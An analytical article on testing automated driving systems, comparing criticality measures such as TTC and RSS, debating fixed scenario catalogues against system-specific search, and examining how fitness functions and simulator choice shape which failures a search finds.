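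The same paper computes required deceleration as $\Delta v^2/d$ instead of the usual $\Delta v^2/(2d)$, which doubles the values. Run A scores 6.3 m/s² instead of 3.1 and now exceeds a limit of 4 m/s². A threshold borrowed from a paper therefore applies only to values computed with that paper's formula.

The effect of changing the limit also depends on the measure. In the simulated crashes that Gamerdinger and colleagues analysed in 2025, raising the TTC limit from 1 to 4 s doubled the share of marked frames but did not detect any additional crashes. Modified TTC, which assumes that both vehicles keep their current acceleration instead of their current speed, marked the other vehicle at some point in 72% of the crashes with a 1 s limit and in 98% with a 4 s limit.

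### Why error rates need an agreed answer

Comparing such rules by sensitivity (the share of critical runs a rule reports) and specificity (the share of uncritical runs it does not report) requires first deciding which runs are critical. If only A is critical, the 1 s TTC rule scores 100% on both measures. If B and C are critical and A is not, it scores 0% on both.

Researchers can check criticality measures against collisions, since nobody disputes that a crash was critical. Gamerdinger and colleagues did so with 159 crash scenarios (4,995 frames) from DeepAccident. They also combined measures in pairs, counting a frame as critical if either measure marked it. The table shows the share of frames marked when they paired TTC, at a limit of 4 s, with a distance measure. TTC alone marked 34.6%.

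| Distance measure | Alone | Together with TTC |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | 18.8% | 41.8% |
| Braking distance plus 10% | 58.3% | 63.7% |
| SURE-VAL, distances for urban roads | 49.8% | 67.7% |
| SACRED, distances for motorways | 97.9% | 97.9% |

RSS and TTC mark different frames, which fits the constructed example. SACRED gains nothing from TTC because it already marks nearly every frame. Gamerdinger and colleagues recommend combinations over single measures, but marking a frame when either measure does can only add marks, so on data made up entirely of crashes a combination cannot score worse than its parts. They also counted every frame before the crash as one that should be marked, although the recordings start several seconds before impact, when a careful driver might have seen nothing wrong.

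They also proposed applying each measure from both vehicles' points of view. This raised the share of crashes that RSS marked from 81% to 98%, probably because RSS puts the duty to keep a distance on the car behind, so an ego vehicle in front breaks no rule when someone drives into it. Counting both directions is sensible for the researchers' purpose, which was to decide which objects the sensors must not miss. But a tester looking for the ego vehicle's own mistakes would get a list that includes other drivers' mistakes.

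The same group later included harmless traffic in its evaluation. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) labelled about 5.5 million objects in DeepAccident as critical or not and compared the labels with each measure's classifications. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

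| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 99% | 8% |
| RSS | 70% | 24% |
| Modified TTC | 8% | 28% |
| SACRED | 8% | 80% |
| Time-to-accident | 8% | 97% |
| Random forest trained on the labels | 93% | 94% |

Time-to-accident was among the best measures on crashes alone, but here about twelve of every thirteen objects it marked as critical were harmless. Modified TTC, SACRED and time-to-accident have very different recalls but almost the same precision, as would be expected if about 8% of all objects were critical and each measure marked objects more or less at random. In that case, time-to-accident's 97% recall would only mean that it marked about 97% of all objects.

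These figures depend on the labels, and the researchers, who say that no standard definition exists, used two labeling methods. The first labels an object critical if RSS, TTC (at 3 s) and a criticality index (squared ego speed divided by TTC) all mark it. Of the three constructed runs, only C would qualify. This method is circular as a test of those measures, because TTC at the same limit would find every object it labels critical. TTC's recall of 8% suggests that most critical labels came from the second method, which marks any object that could reach the ego vehicle's path, given how sharply the object can turn. A TTC rule that assumes steady motion is not designed to find those objects.

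The researchers trained and tested the random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the same labels. Its inputs include the positions, speeds and object types that the path-based method uses to compute its answer. The 94% therefore mostly shows that the model can reproduce the labelling rule, and gives little evidence about whether the rule identifies real danger.

### Comparing the measures with each other

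Without an agreed answer, researchers can still check how often measures agree with one another. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) does this for 33 measures published between 1967 and 2022, in 51 versions with different parameters. The American road safety agency funded the work. The study is limited to one car following another on a straight road, because all 33 measures cover that situation.

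The comparison uses two sets of recordings. HighD contains ordinary traffic filmed on German highways, with no collisions. VICE comes from track tests of seven cars, six of which are models sold in the United States with driver assistance. Its 1,366 car-following incidents include 117 collisions.

Measures in seconds, metres and m/s² have no common scale, so Singh and colleagues compared orderings. For each pair of recorded moments, a measure ranks one as more dangerous or both as equal. The agreement index is the share of pairs that two measures rank the same way. On the constructed runs, distance and TTC agree on two pairs out of three (0.67), and distance and the RSS margin agree on none. The average over all ten pairings of the five measures is 0.4, below the 0.5 that random orderings would reach. For rules with yes-or-no answers, the index is the share of moments on which two rules give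 the same verdict.

| Recordings | Orderings of moments | Yes-or-no verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| HighD, ordinary highway traffic | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| VICE, track tests with collisions | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Across all comparisons, average agreement was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so some measures agreed almost always and others hardly ever. TTC and modified TTC differ only in what they assume about acceleration, yet they agreed on just 67% of pairs in HighD.

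Singh and colleagues attribute the 0.92 to the many dangerous events in the track tests, on which the measures tend to agree. Another explanation is that most moments in those recordings are harmless under any rule, and two rules that rarely raise an alarm will agree most of the time whatever they detect. For Car 5, a rule that looks one second ahead for an unavoidable collision marked 1.1% of moments as unsafe, and a rule based on stopping distances marked 6.5%. These two rules must agree on at least 92% of moments even if they never mark the same one as unsafe.

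On HighD, much of the disagreement between measures comes from a few strict rules. Singh and colleagues applied an early version of UN Regulation 157, which covered speeds up to 60 km/h, by treating every faster moment with a car ahead as unsafe. Because HighD records German highway traffic, this rule marked nearly every moment with a car ahead as unsafe.

The worst car also depends on the measure. For the five cars with enough data, the table gives the share of moments that each rule marked as unsafe. The collision rate is the number of collisions per unit of distance.

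| | Car 1 | Car 4 | Car 5 | Car 6 | Car 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate (× 10⁻⁵) | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 0.31 | 2.87 |
| TTC below 3 s | 3.8% | 15.3% | 20.3% | 5.4% | 16.5% |
| Could not stop behind the car ahead | 0.04% | 1.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| UN Regulation 157 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 14.2% | 1.3% | 13.2% |

All three rules correctly separate Cars 5 and 7 from the rest, but they all rank Car 5 as the worst, although Car 7 collided most often. The UN rule rates Car 6 as the safest of the five, although it had collisions and Cars 1 and 4 had none. I left the paper's RSS results out of the table because they look wrong.

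 A version with a response time of 1.9 s must demand a larger gap than one with 0.12 s, yet it marks only 0.6% of Car 5's moments, against 14.8%.)

Singh and colleagues conclude that agreement with established measures can't justify a new one, because the established measures don't agree with each other. Their study doesn't show which measures are right. It also covers the easiest case, and it leaves out post-encroachment time and related measures because those need crossing paths.

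### Where the measures do agree

Schütt and colleagues found more agreement at intersections. Their 2022 study varied the pedestrian's delay, the ego vehicle's starting position and another car's speed, which gave 625,000 possible test cases that would take 217 days to run at thirty seconds each. They searched this space with each of five measures: straight-line distance, distance along the paths, gap time, post-encroachment time and worst-time-to-collision. About 430 simulations were enough to map the critical areas.

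Similar areas were critical under all five measures. In the right-turn scenario, the critical test cases were those in which the ego vehicle reached the junction just behind a truck that hid the pedestrian. Gap time and distance along the paths were the most sensitive measures. Schütt and colleagues judged the similarity by comparing coloured maps by eye and calculated no agreement index, so the finding is imprecise. They also used a simple driving function.

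The two studies are compatible. Distance, gap time and TTC all approach zero as two road users come close to touching, so a near-collision with a hidden pedestrian will rank as critical under any of them. Schütt and colleagues also studied only one pair of road users at one junction, whereas Singh and colleagues compared moments across every speed and gap on a highway. The choice of measure should matter most for borderline runs and for parameter ranges that mix slow and fast driving.

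*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes further and calls the established measures redundant. It ranks objects in nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings, by measures that include TTC, headway, required deceleration and time exposed TTC. Every pair of measures had a rank correlation above 0.69 in magnitude, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

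Even with a correlation of 0.69, two measures order about one pair in four differently if the data are bell-shaped. The paper also applies a collision check to the objects, which probably removes many cases like run B, where no collision is expected. Without B, distance, TTC and headway rank A ahead of C, but required deceleration and RSS still rank C first.

The paper's new measure of sideways evasion had a correlation below 0.15 with TTC, headway and required deceleration. For a tester who wants a second objective that adds information, a steering measure is therefore a better candidate than another braking measure. Correlations also depend on geometric details. The paper's other new measure, MDR, had a correlation of at most 0.41 with the established measures under one collision check, but 0.68 with required deceleration under another.

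### Replacing the single limit

Some researchers no longer look for a single measure with a single limit. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) matches measures to types of conflict and describes a two-dimensional TTC based on the outlines of both road users.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) sets measures separately for each driving skill, such as post-encroachment time for intersections and roundabouts. It scores braking on a scale instead of against a limit. A score of 0 means that the car braked just hard enough to keep a clearance of 4 m, and 1 means just hard enough to keep 0.75 m. For a car travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 20 m ahead, keeping 4 m takes 3.1 m/s², and keeping 0.75 m takes 2.6 m/s². Average braking of 2.86 m/s² scores about 0.5, and anything below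 2.6 m/s² scores above 1.

This scale adjusts to speed and distance, and it can also reveal a car that brakes too hard, which no minimum-TTC rule would. The two clearances still have to be chosen, and the paper uses 0.5 m and 0 m for cut-ins.

*Fingerprint of a Traffic Scene* (2022) scales many measures to run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (critical) and plots them together on a spider chart, with one spoke per measure. A larger enclosed area means a more critical scene. A measure that doesn't apply leaves a gap, so a chart with no values for the crossing-path measures may represent a motorway merge.

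The area of a radar chart is unreliable as a single score because it depends on the order of the spokes. With four spokes, the values 1, 1, 0, 0 give an area of 0.5, but the same values in the order 1, 0, 1, 0 give zero. Testers can use the chart to see why two runs differ, but they shouldn't rank runs by its area.

### Whether a test case is critical in itself

So far only the measures have changed, but a different driving system changes the runs too. Suppose a recording contains a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing 3.2 s after the start, and the ego vehicle begins 56 m from the crossing. At 14 m/s, the ego vehicle is 11.2 m away when the pedestrian appears and must brake at 8.75 m/s² to stop in time. A system that drives at 12 m/s is 17.6 m away and needs 4.1 m/s², and one that drives at 10 m/s needs only 2.1 m/s², so an emergency for the first system is routine for the last. To test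 the 12 m/s system as hard as the 14 m/s one, the pedestrian would have to step out about 0.8 s later.

Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2020) use counterexamples in *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea* to argue that the quality of a test depends on the system being tested, and that naive reuse can leave faulty behaviour undetected. They apply this argument to recorded drives and to "test catalogs", which they describe as widely used in industry.

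Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt (2021), in *Tests für automatisierte und autonome Fahrsysteme*, start from the idea that a good test targets a potential fault at reasonable cost. They reason that without some assumption about likely faults, no test in a class is better than any other, so a tester may as well pick at random.

Their example is a lane-change assistant that pulls in too close behind another car. To fix this, the engineers make it more cautious and rerun the test that exposed the fault. The assistant now stays in its lane, so the test no longer serves its purpose of finding the smallest distance during a lane change. The cautious assistant may still pull in too close in another situation.

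Pretschner and colleagues accept that it sounds plausible to say the test now checks instead that the assistant does not change lanes in this situation. But they see no reason to prefer this test over the countless others in which the assistant stays in its lane. They conclude that replaying recorded drives is no better than random testing.

They do see a use for recordings. Software can group recorded drives into scenario types, and engineers can compare the result with their own list to find types or parameters they forgot.

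The argument is strongest for planning and decision-making, where the system shapes the situation, but it may also hold for perception. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that searching through external influences alone may miss the scenarios with the highest risk for a given system. It also warns that results for two similar test cases may not hold for the values between them.

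### The case for a fixed catalogue

A fixed catalogue makes systems comparable. If each manufacturer searches for its own worst cases, a regulator receives results from different tests, and the manufacturer with the weakest search reports the best results. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* requires that test results be reproducible and that testers state their criteria, which is easier with a list that anyone can rerun. In the pedestrian example, the system that drives at 10 m/s passes easily because it chose a safer speed, and a regulator would want the test to reward that.

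According to Schütt's *Exploration and Cluster-Based Analysis of Simulated Logical Scenarios*, an EU regulation of August 2022 requires a minimum set of traffic scenarios wherever they are relevant to the system's operating conditions. It also sets TTC thresholds for avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

Companies also reuse tests. Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo uses an issue-tracking system to record the concrete scenarios in each programme's final evaluation set, so that reviewers can trace and approve every one. Waymo's engineers leave out scenarios that do not suit a given vehicle platform and build sets from ranges of parameter values, so the sets are not universal.

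*Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) reports a survey in which 55% of practitioners supported using simulators to replay recorded drives against a new release. Pretschner and colleagues would point out in reply that regression tests, which check that an update has broken nothing, are meant for functions the update did not touch. But engineers often don't know which functions those are, especially when they have retrained a neural network.

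Random testing is a poor way to find faults, but it is the right way to estimate how often a system will crash, provided that the recordings represent real traffic. A catalogue of recorded drives can therefore help estimate the overall crash rate even if none of its entries is a good test in Pretschner and colleagues' sense.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because both can use the same scenario types and parameter ranges for every system and search anew for the worst values in each one. Hauer and colleagues propose something close to this. It is still unclear whether a fixed list of values adds enough to be worth running alongside the search. The main risk of such a list is that developers tune their systems to it.

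### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A counterexample shows that reuse can fail, but not how often. To measure that, researchers would need to plant faults in perhaps five driving systems, including successive releases of one of them. The planted faults would also provide the agreed standard for judging tests that is now missing, because a test would count as good if it exposed one.

For each system, researchers would search a few parameterized scenarios and keep, say, the fifty best tests. They would add a published catalogue and a random sample of the same size, run every set on every system, and count the faults each set exposes. They would have to use a single reference driver to screen out unavoidable collisions, because otherwise a set full of unavoidable cut-ins would seem good at exposing faults.

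If tests found for one system expose nearly as many faults in the others as tests found for those systems do, catalogues are worthwhile because the search has to run only once. If they do no better than the random sample, Hauer and colleagues' conclusion holds beyond their counterexamples. The result may well lie in between, with tests carrying over between releases of one system but not between manufacturers.

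A search runs hundreds of simulations to find its fifty tests, while a catalogue runs fifty, so the researchers should report faults per simulation as well as faults per test. They should also repeat the searches with several measures, since tests that minimise distance might carry over between systems better or worse than tests that minimise the RSS margin.

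## How the objective changes what a search finds

In a search, the fitness function determines which tests the simulator runs, because it picks the parents of each new batch. An engineer who ranks a fixed set of runs by TTC can later calculate headway from the same traces and find the tailgating that TTC missed. But a search that minimises TTC drops a run in which the ego vehicle tailgates at 8 m, so it never tries the variants in which the gap is 5 m or the car ahead brakes. Rescoring can't recover those variants because they were never simulated.

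Changing only the weighting within an objective can have a large effect on what a search finds. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) combines the two kinds of function named in its title and uses a parameter to set the balance between them. In 34 of 39 test problems, changing that parameter changed the share of runs that revealed a failure. The difference between the best and worst settings ranged from 2 to 62 percentage points and averaged 23.6. No single setting was best for every problem. The systems under test were models of control systems, not complete driving systems, but the search loop is the same.

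### One combined score or several objectives

A combined score can hide which quantity the search is mainly optimising. *PAFOT* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) describes a genetic algorithm that moves two other cars around the ego vehicle on a grid. It minimises the sum of four quantities: the smallest estimated TTC, the smallest distance, a "safety distance" and the running time of the scenario. The paper gives no weights. If all four count equally, one second is worth one metre, and the running time can easily outweigh the rest. A run ends at a collision or after 60 s, so running time alone gives a crash at 15 s a 25-point advantage over a crash at 40 s, while the smallest TTCs of two dangerous runs may differ by only a second or two. The search would then mostly favour early crashes.

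The safety distance has a different problem. Its formula is

$$SD = (v_1 - v_2)\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_1 - a_2)\,t^2$$

with $t$ = 3 s. Suppose vehicle 1 is the ego vehicle, as in the paper's other formulas, and it is following vehicle 2. Closing in at a steady 10 m/s gives +30 m, and dropping back at 10 m/s gives −30 m. Minimising this term therefore favours runs in which the ego vehicle drops back. The search still found thousands of collisions, so the other terms must have made up for it. With four separate values per run, someone would probably have noticed the sign.

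Weights also determine which kind of test ranks first. Three runs from the earlier OpenSBT table are on the Pareto front: B hits the pedestrian at 8 m/s, C misses by 0.4 m at 12 m/s, and E misses by 3 m at 15 m/s. If each run's score is its distance minus $w$ times its speed, and lower scores are better, B ranks first when $w$ is below 0.1, C when $w$ is between 0.1 and about 0.87, and E when it is higher. The collision therefore ranks first only if the tester values an extra 1 m/s at less than 10 cm of distance, and few testers would think of choosing a weight in those terms.

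Some runs on the Pareto front can't rank first under any weights. An additional run that passes the pedestrian at 0.3 m and 9 m/s would be one example. It would be on the front because no other run is both as close and as fast. But it would beat B only if $w$ is above 0.3 and C only if $w$ is below 0.033, and no weight meets both conditions.

Keeping the objectives separate avoids both problems, and there is some evidence that it helps. *TESTNAV* (2026) searches for combinations of input disturbances that degrade a system's performance while changing its input as little as possible. In one comparison, it scored 0.704 for how quickly it recovered the Pareto front, compared with 0.557 for a greedy search on a combined score and 0.510 for random search. However, the comparison covers general robustness testing rather than driving scenarios, and measuring recovery of the Pareto front favors a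 Pareto search.

A Pareto-optimal run need not be a failure. If the system handles every test well, the front consists of the least comfortable safe runs. If the search finds failures, whether the front includes any of them depends on how the criticality function relates to the objectives. Suppose a run fails when the car comes closer than 1 m while moving faster than 1 m/s, and the search minimises distance and maximises speed. Any run that dominates a failure is at least as close and at least as fast, so it fails too. The front must therefore contain at least one failure if the search found any.

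The guarantee no longer holds when the criticality function depends on something the objectives leave out. Suppose only avoidable collisions count as critical. In one run, a pedestrian steps out 5 m ahead and the car unavoidably hits them at 12 m/s. In another, the car has the pedestrian in view for three seconds, brakes late and hits them at 6 m/s. The faster collision dominates the slower one, so the front contains only the unavoidable collision, and an engineer who looks only at the front will miss the avoidable one that the search found.

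As with nested scores, testers should therefore apply the criticality function to every run. It also helps to turn whatever that function checks into an objective, because otherwise the search finds such failures only by accident. In this example, the objective could be the time the car had to react.

### Using the verdict to steer

Sorokin and Kerscher use the pass-or-fail verdict during the search itself. Their method starts with several rounds of NSGA-II, after which the criticality function labels every test so far as failing or passing. A support vector machine, a classifier that can learn curved boundaries, uses these labels to estimate where in the parameter space the failures lie. The software draws 30 new tests from that region, runs them, and starts the next rounds from the best failing tests.

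An older method does something similar with decision trees, which cut the parameter space into boxes that tend to include corners where nothing fails. Sorokin and Kerscher compared both methods and random testing on the automated parking system with a crossing pedestrian. With about 1,000 tests per search and ten repetitions, the support vector machine version found 93 distinct failing tests on average, the decision tree version 69 and random testing 28.

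The researchers divided the failing area into a grid with 50 steps for closeness and 50 for speed, and counted two failures as distinct if they fell into different cells. The car's top speed was 3 m/s, so each cell is only about 0.06 m/s wide, and two nearly identical failures at 2.0 and 2.1 m/s count as distinct. The failures in the 93 tests may therefore come from a few faults, or from one.

Because the verdict also guides the search, relabelling the stored runs afterwards cannot fully make up for a wrong threshold. Sorokin and Kerscher add that their method may work less well on a system that seldom fails, because the classifier has few failures to learn from. This may apply to driving systems close to release, which should seldom fail.

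### Rewarding danger or rewarding variety

A search for the most dangerous run tends to keep finding the same kind of danger. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 consecutive steps of AV-Fuzzer, a well-known tool whose genetic algorithm scores runs by distance. The collisions AV-Fuzzer found were mostly of one type. A few similar runs had the best scores, so the algorithm kept choosing them as parents, and their offspring crashed in the same way.

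Chen and colleagues' alternative has two stages. The first looks for traffic conflicts, which they define as two vehicles reaching the same place within 3 s of each other. Its fitness value is simply the number of conflicts in the run. To create more of them, the software looks for places that two vehicles pass up to 15 s apart and speeds up or slows down the other car to shrink the interval. After five rounds, the run with the most conflicts goes to the second stage, which tries to turn conflicts into collisions. The second stage scores runs by

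$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(3 - \Delta t_i) + (3 - \Delta t_{\min})$$

where $N$ is the number of conflicts, $\Delta t_i$ is the interval in conflict $i$ in seconds, and higher is better.

The two stages can rank the same runs in opposite orders. A run with three conflicts, at intervals of 0.5, 1 and 2.5 s, scores 3 in the first stage and about 4.2 in the second. A run with a single conflict at 0.5 s scores 1 in the first stage and 5 in the second. A search that used only the second formula would prefer the run with one conflict and miss the two additional conflicts in the other run, each of which might have led to a different crash.

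The definition of a conflict is broad enough to include ordinary highway driving, because a car following another at a headway of 2 s reaches every point on the road 2 s after the car ahead. This breadth would make it a poor criticality function, but it is harmless in a first stage that only supplies starting points.

Chen and colleagues tested Baidu's driving system Apollo in the LGSVL simulator, on a straight road with two other cars. They compared their method with AV-Fuzzer and with MOSAT, which combines several objectives and builds the other cars' movements from ready-made manoeuvres. Each search had 1,600 steps, and the figures in the table are averages over three repetitions.

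| | Two-stage search | AV-Fuzzer | MOSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 310 | 302 | 266 |
| Types of collision | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Steps to the first collision | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| Steps until the last new type | 1,045 | 699 | 802 |

The two-stage search and AV-Fuzzer crashed the car about equally often, but the two-stage search found twice as many types of collision. A second experiment, with the whole map and three other cars, compared the two-stage search with Legend, which uses a language model to turn accident reports into scenarios. The two-stage search found 178 collisions of 13 types, and Legend found 110 collisions of 11 types.

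It is less clear how much of this comes from the objective, because the methods also differ in how they change test cases from one round to the next. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing parts of their method. Without the conflict stage, it found 197 collisions of 7 types. When they also replaced the targeted changes with random ones, it found 123 collisions of 4 types. The targeted changes therefore added three types and the conflict stage four. MOSAT found 9 types with a fitness function based on closeness, which also suggests that better ways of changing test cases can make up for much of what a narrow objective misses.

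Even removing the conflict stage doesn't isolate the objective's effect, because it removes both the stage's fitness function and its changes to the test cases. The researchers sorted the collisions into types by looking at the vehicles' paths and actions. They published videos of every type so others can check, but a stricter reviewer might merge some of them.

### A search that ignores danger altogether

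The tool in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, called EVITA, doesn't score danger at all. Every vehicle in its scenarios runs the driving system under test. EVITA counts an interaction whenever a vehicle clearly changes its planned path from one time step to the next and another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign probably explains the change. Its first objective is the total number of interactions:

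$$f_{\text{int}}(s) = \sum_{\text{vehicles}} \bigl(\text{number of time steps with an interaction}\bigr)$$

The second objective rewards novelty. EVITA sorts the interactions by the direction in which the plan changed, such as further left, or shorter because the vehicle now intends to slow down. The eight counts form a vector $c_s$ for scenario $s$. Its novelty is the distance to the most similar earlier scenario:

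$$f_{\text{div}}(s) = \min_{k}\,\lVert c_s - c_{s_k} \rVert$$

With only two of the directions, earlier scenarios might have interaction counts of (4, 3) and (0, 6). A new scenario with counts of (4, 2) is at distance 1 from the first and 5.7 from the second, so its novelty is 1. A scenario with counts of (8, 4) has the same mix but twice as many interactions, and its novelty is 4.1. The formula therefore favours long, busy scenarios as well as unusual ones. Dividing each count by the total would remove this effect. The third objective has the opposite effect because EVITA minimises the number of vehicles.

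The paper compares EVITA with DoppelTest, which uses its pass-or-fail rules, such as those against collisions and traffic violations, as fitness functions. With the FrenetiX planner, EVITA found more distinct collisions than DoppelTest on all five road networks. With Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions, 14 of them distinct, while DoppelTest found 30, 4 of them distinct.

The paper says these results confirm that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The Apollo experiment doesn't fit that explanation well. Both tools triggered about the same number of interactions there, and DoppelTest covered slightly more kinds of them, but EVITA still found over three times as many distinct collisions. Something else must have helped EVITA, perhaps that DoppelTest's rules give a search little indication of progress until a rule is broken.

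Older evidence also suggests that variety should not be a goal in itself. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) generated road maps to cover as many different situations as possible and planted seven faults in the simulated car, one at a time. The method covered more situations than the one it was compared with in the same computing time. But across coverage levels from 38% to 68%, coverage was only weakly related to how many faults the tests exposed. Variety helps if the tests differ in ways that affect whether they expose faults, but testers don't know in advance which differences those are.

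Adding variety to a search for danger has had mixed results too. In their 2024 study of Pareto search, Sorokin and colleagues gave NSGA-II an extra objective for diversity and had it replace some of its weaker tests with random ones. These changes improved its coverage of the failing inputs relative to random testing by 52.1% on average, but it still did no better than random testing. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (2026) searches for several maxima of a single criticality measure. This should find different dangers if the measure has a maximum for each, but it will miss any danger the measure does not register, such as steady tailgating under TTC.

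### How to count success

Each tool in the Chen comparison is best on at least one measure. The two-stage search finds the most collisions and the most types, MOSAT has the earliest first collision, and AV-Fuzzer takes the fewest steps to find its last new type. That last measure is misleading because a search that stops finding new types early does well on it. Researchers can therefore make their method look good by choosing the measure that matches its objective.

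| Tool | What the search rewards | What the paper counts |
|---|---|---|
| PAFOT | closeness and short runs | collisions, time to a collision |
| Support vector machine search | failing tests, closeness and speed | failing tests in different cells for closeness and speed |
| Two-stage search | many conflicts, then closeness | types of collision |
| EVITA | many and unusual interactions | interactions, distinct collisions |

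Over ten repetitions, 3,981 of PAFOT's 4,945 runs ended in a collision, compared with 2,438 of 4,327 for AV-Fuzzer and 997 of 4,000 for random testing. PAFOT's collisions also came sooner, after an average of 20.7 s, compared with 34.3 s for AV-Fuzzer. But PAFOT's fitness function favors short runs, and since a run stops at the collision, early collisions also save computing time. PAFOT found about 103 collisions per hour of testing and AV-Fuzzer about 45. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues did not count types of collision, so we can't tell whether the 3,981 collisions expose many weaknesses or one.

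Raw collision counts also depend heavily on the system under test. AV-Fuzzer caused collisions in 56% of its runs here, where CARLA's built-in traffic controller drove the ego vehicle, and in about 19% of its steps against Apollo. Random testing caused collisions with CARLA's controller a quarter of the time. A method that outperforms another against this weak controller may not do so against a better one.

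Counting distinct collisions is more informative, but each paper defines "distinct" differently. EVITA's grid combines eight points of impact, eleven speed bands and eleven angle bands, which gives 968 possible types. The grid puts rear-end crashes at 19 and 21 km/h in different speed bands, while Chen and colleagues would probably count them as one type. The 14 distinct collisions from one paper therefore can't be compared directly with the 11 types from the other.

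The number of steps to the first failure suits a developer who retests after fixing each fault. It favours methods that start close to known dangers. Legend, which starts from accident reports, needed 11 steps, while the two-stage search, which starts from random scenarios, needed 20. However, the count leaves out everything after the first crash, and it can vary a lot between repetitions. In three repetitions on the full map, the two-stage search needed 11, 12 and 36 steps.

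Planted faults avoid this bias because a test that exposes one is a success whether the search targeted closeness, conflicts or novelty. They would also allow a fair test of fixed catalogues.

### Whether a failure happens again

All these counts assume that a reported failure is real. The same test can pass on one run and fail on the next, for instance because of timing between the simulator and the driving system, and simulators also differ in their physics and graphics. A search makes this worse because it selects extreme results, so it generates new tests from a glitch that looks like a severe failure.

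In 2025 work on simulator ensembles, Sorokin and colleagues made agreement between simulators part of the objective. Their search runs each road in two simulators and uses four objectives: the car's largest distance from the lane centre in each simulator, the difference between those two values, and the distance to earlier tests. They tried it on three lane-keeping systems with the simulators BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity. To check the results, they reran a sample of failures five times in each simulator that the search had not used, and accepted a failure only if it occurred every time. They accepted 70% of the sampled failures from this method, 65% from a method that searches in two simulators separately and then swaps the tests, and 47% from a search in a single simulator.

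The last comparison favors the ensemble, because a failure from the two-simulator search had to recur in only one other simulator, while a failure from the single-simulator search had to recur in two. If each simulator independently confirmed 70% of failures, both would confirm 49%, which is close to the measured figure. Simulators probably agree more often than that, because an extreme road is hard in all of them, so the ensemble may still have an advantage. The choice of which simulators to pair also matters. BeamNG with Donkey reached 99% and 98% on two of the systems but 25% on the third.

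A high rate of agreement between simulators can also be weak evidence that they find the same failures. For SimFusion, Sorokin and colleagues ran the same scenarios in a simple and a detailed simulator. The two gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but in nearly all of these neither simulator showed a failure. They agreed on a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios.

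In a cut-in scenario, six searches that used only the simple simulator ran about 610 tests each, and none found a failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator had time for only 320 tests but found 129 confirmed failures on average. Both used the same scenario and fitness function, so a search with a good objective can still fail if the objective is calculated from the wrong physics.

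### Changing only the objective

Most of these studies compare whole tools, which differ in their objectives, in how they change test cases, and sometimes in the scenarios they can express. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would have to change only the fitness function and keep the driving system, scenario, algorithm and budget the same.

The parking tests by Bühler and Wegener, the intersection searches by Schütt and colleagues, and the RSS searches by Hekmatnejad and colleagues each used more than one objective on the same system.

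*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) combines two measures with two rules for picking the next test and runs ten simulations for each combination. The measures are the ego vehicle's largest sideways displacement, which is continuous, and the status returned by the driving function's solver, which is discrete. The software could use the continuous measure to build a useful model of where the critical cases lay, but with the discrete one it had to rely on exploring widely. A greedy search guided by sideways displacement had difficulty finding the solver failures. Ten simulations per combination are too few to show how large these differences are.

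A larger version would be feasible. At SimFusion's three hours per search, testing six objectives with ten repetitions each would take 180 hours, compared with about 1,395 hours for the simulator ensemble experiments. The objectives could be, for example, smallest distance, TTC, RSS margin, number of conflicts, novelty and a random control. Every search would start from the same first batches and change test cases in the same way, so it could not use changes designed for one objective, such as those that target conflicts.

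Researchers would then score every stored run with all the other objectives. If the TTC search exposes a planted fault that the conflict search misses, they can use the stored runs to find out why. Either the conflict search never came near the fault and would need wider exploration, or it simulated a run close to the fault but scored that run poorly and would need a different fitness function.
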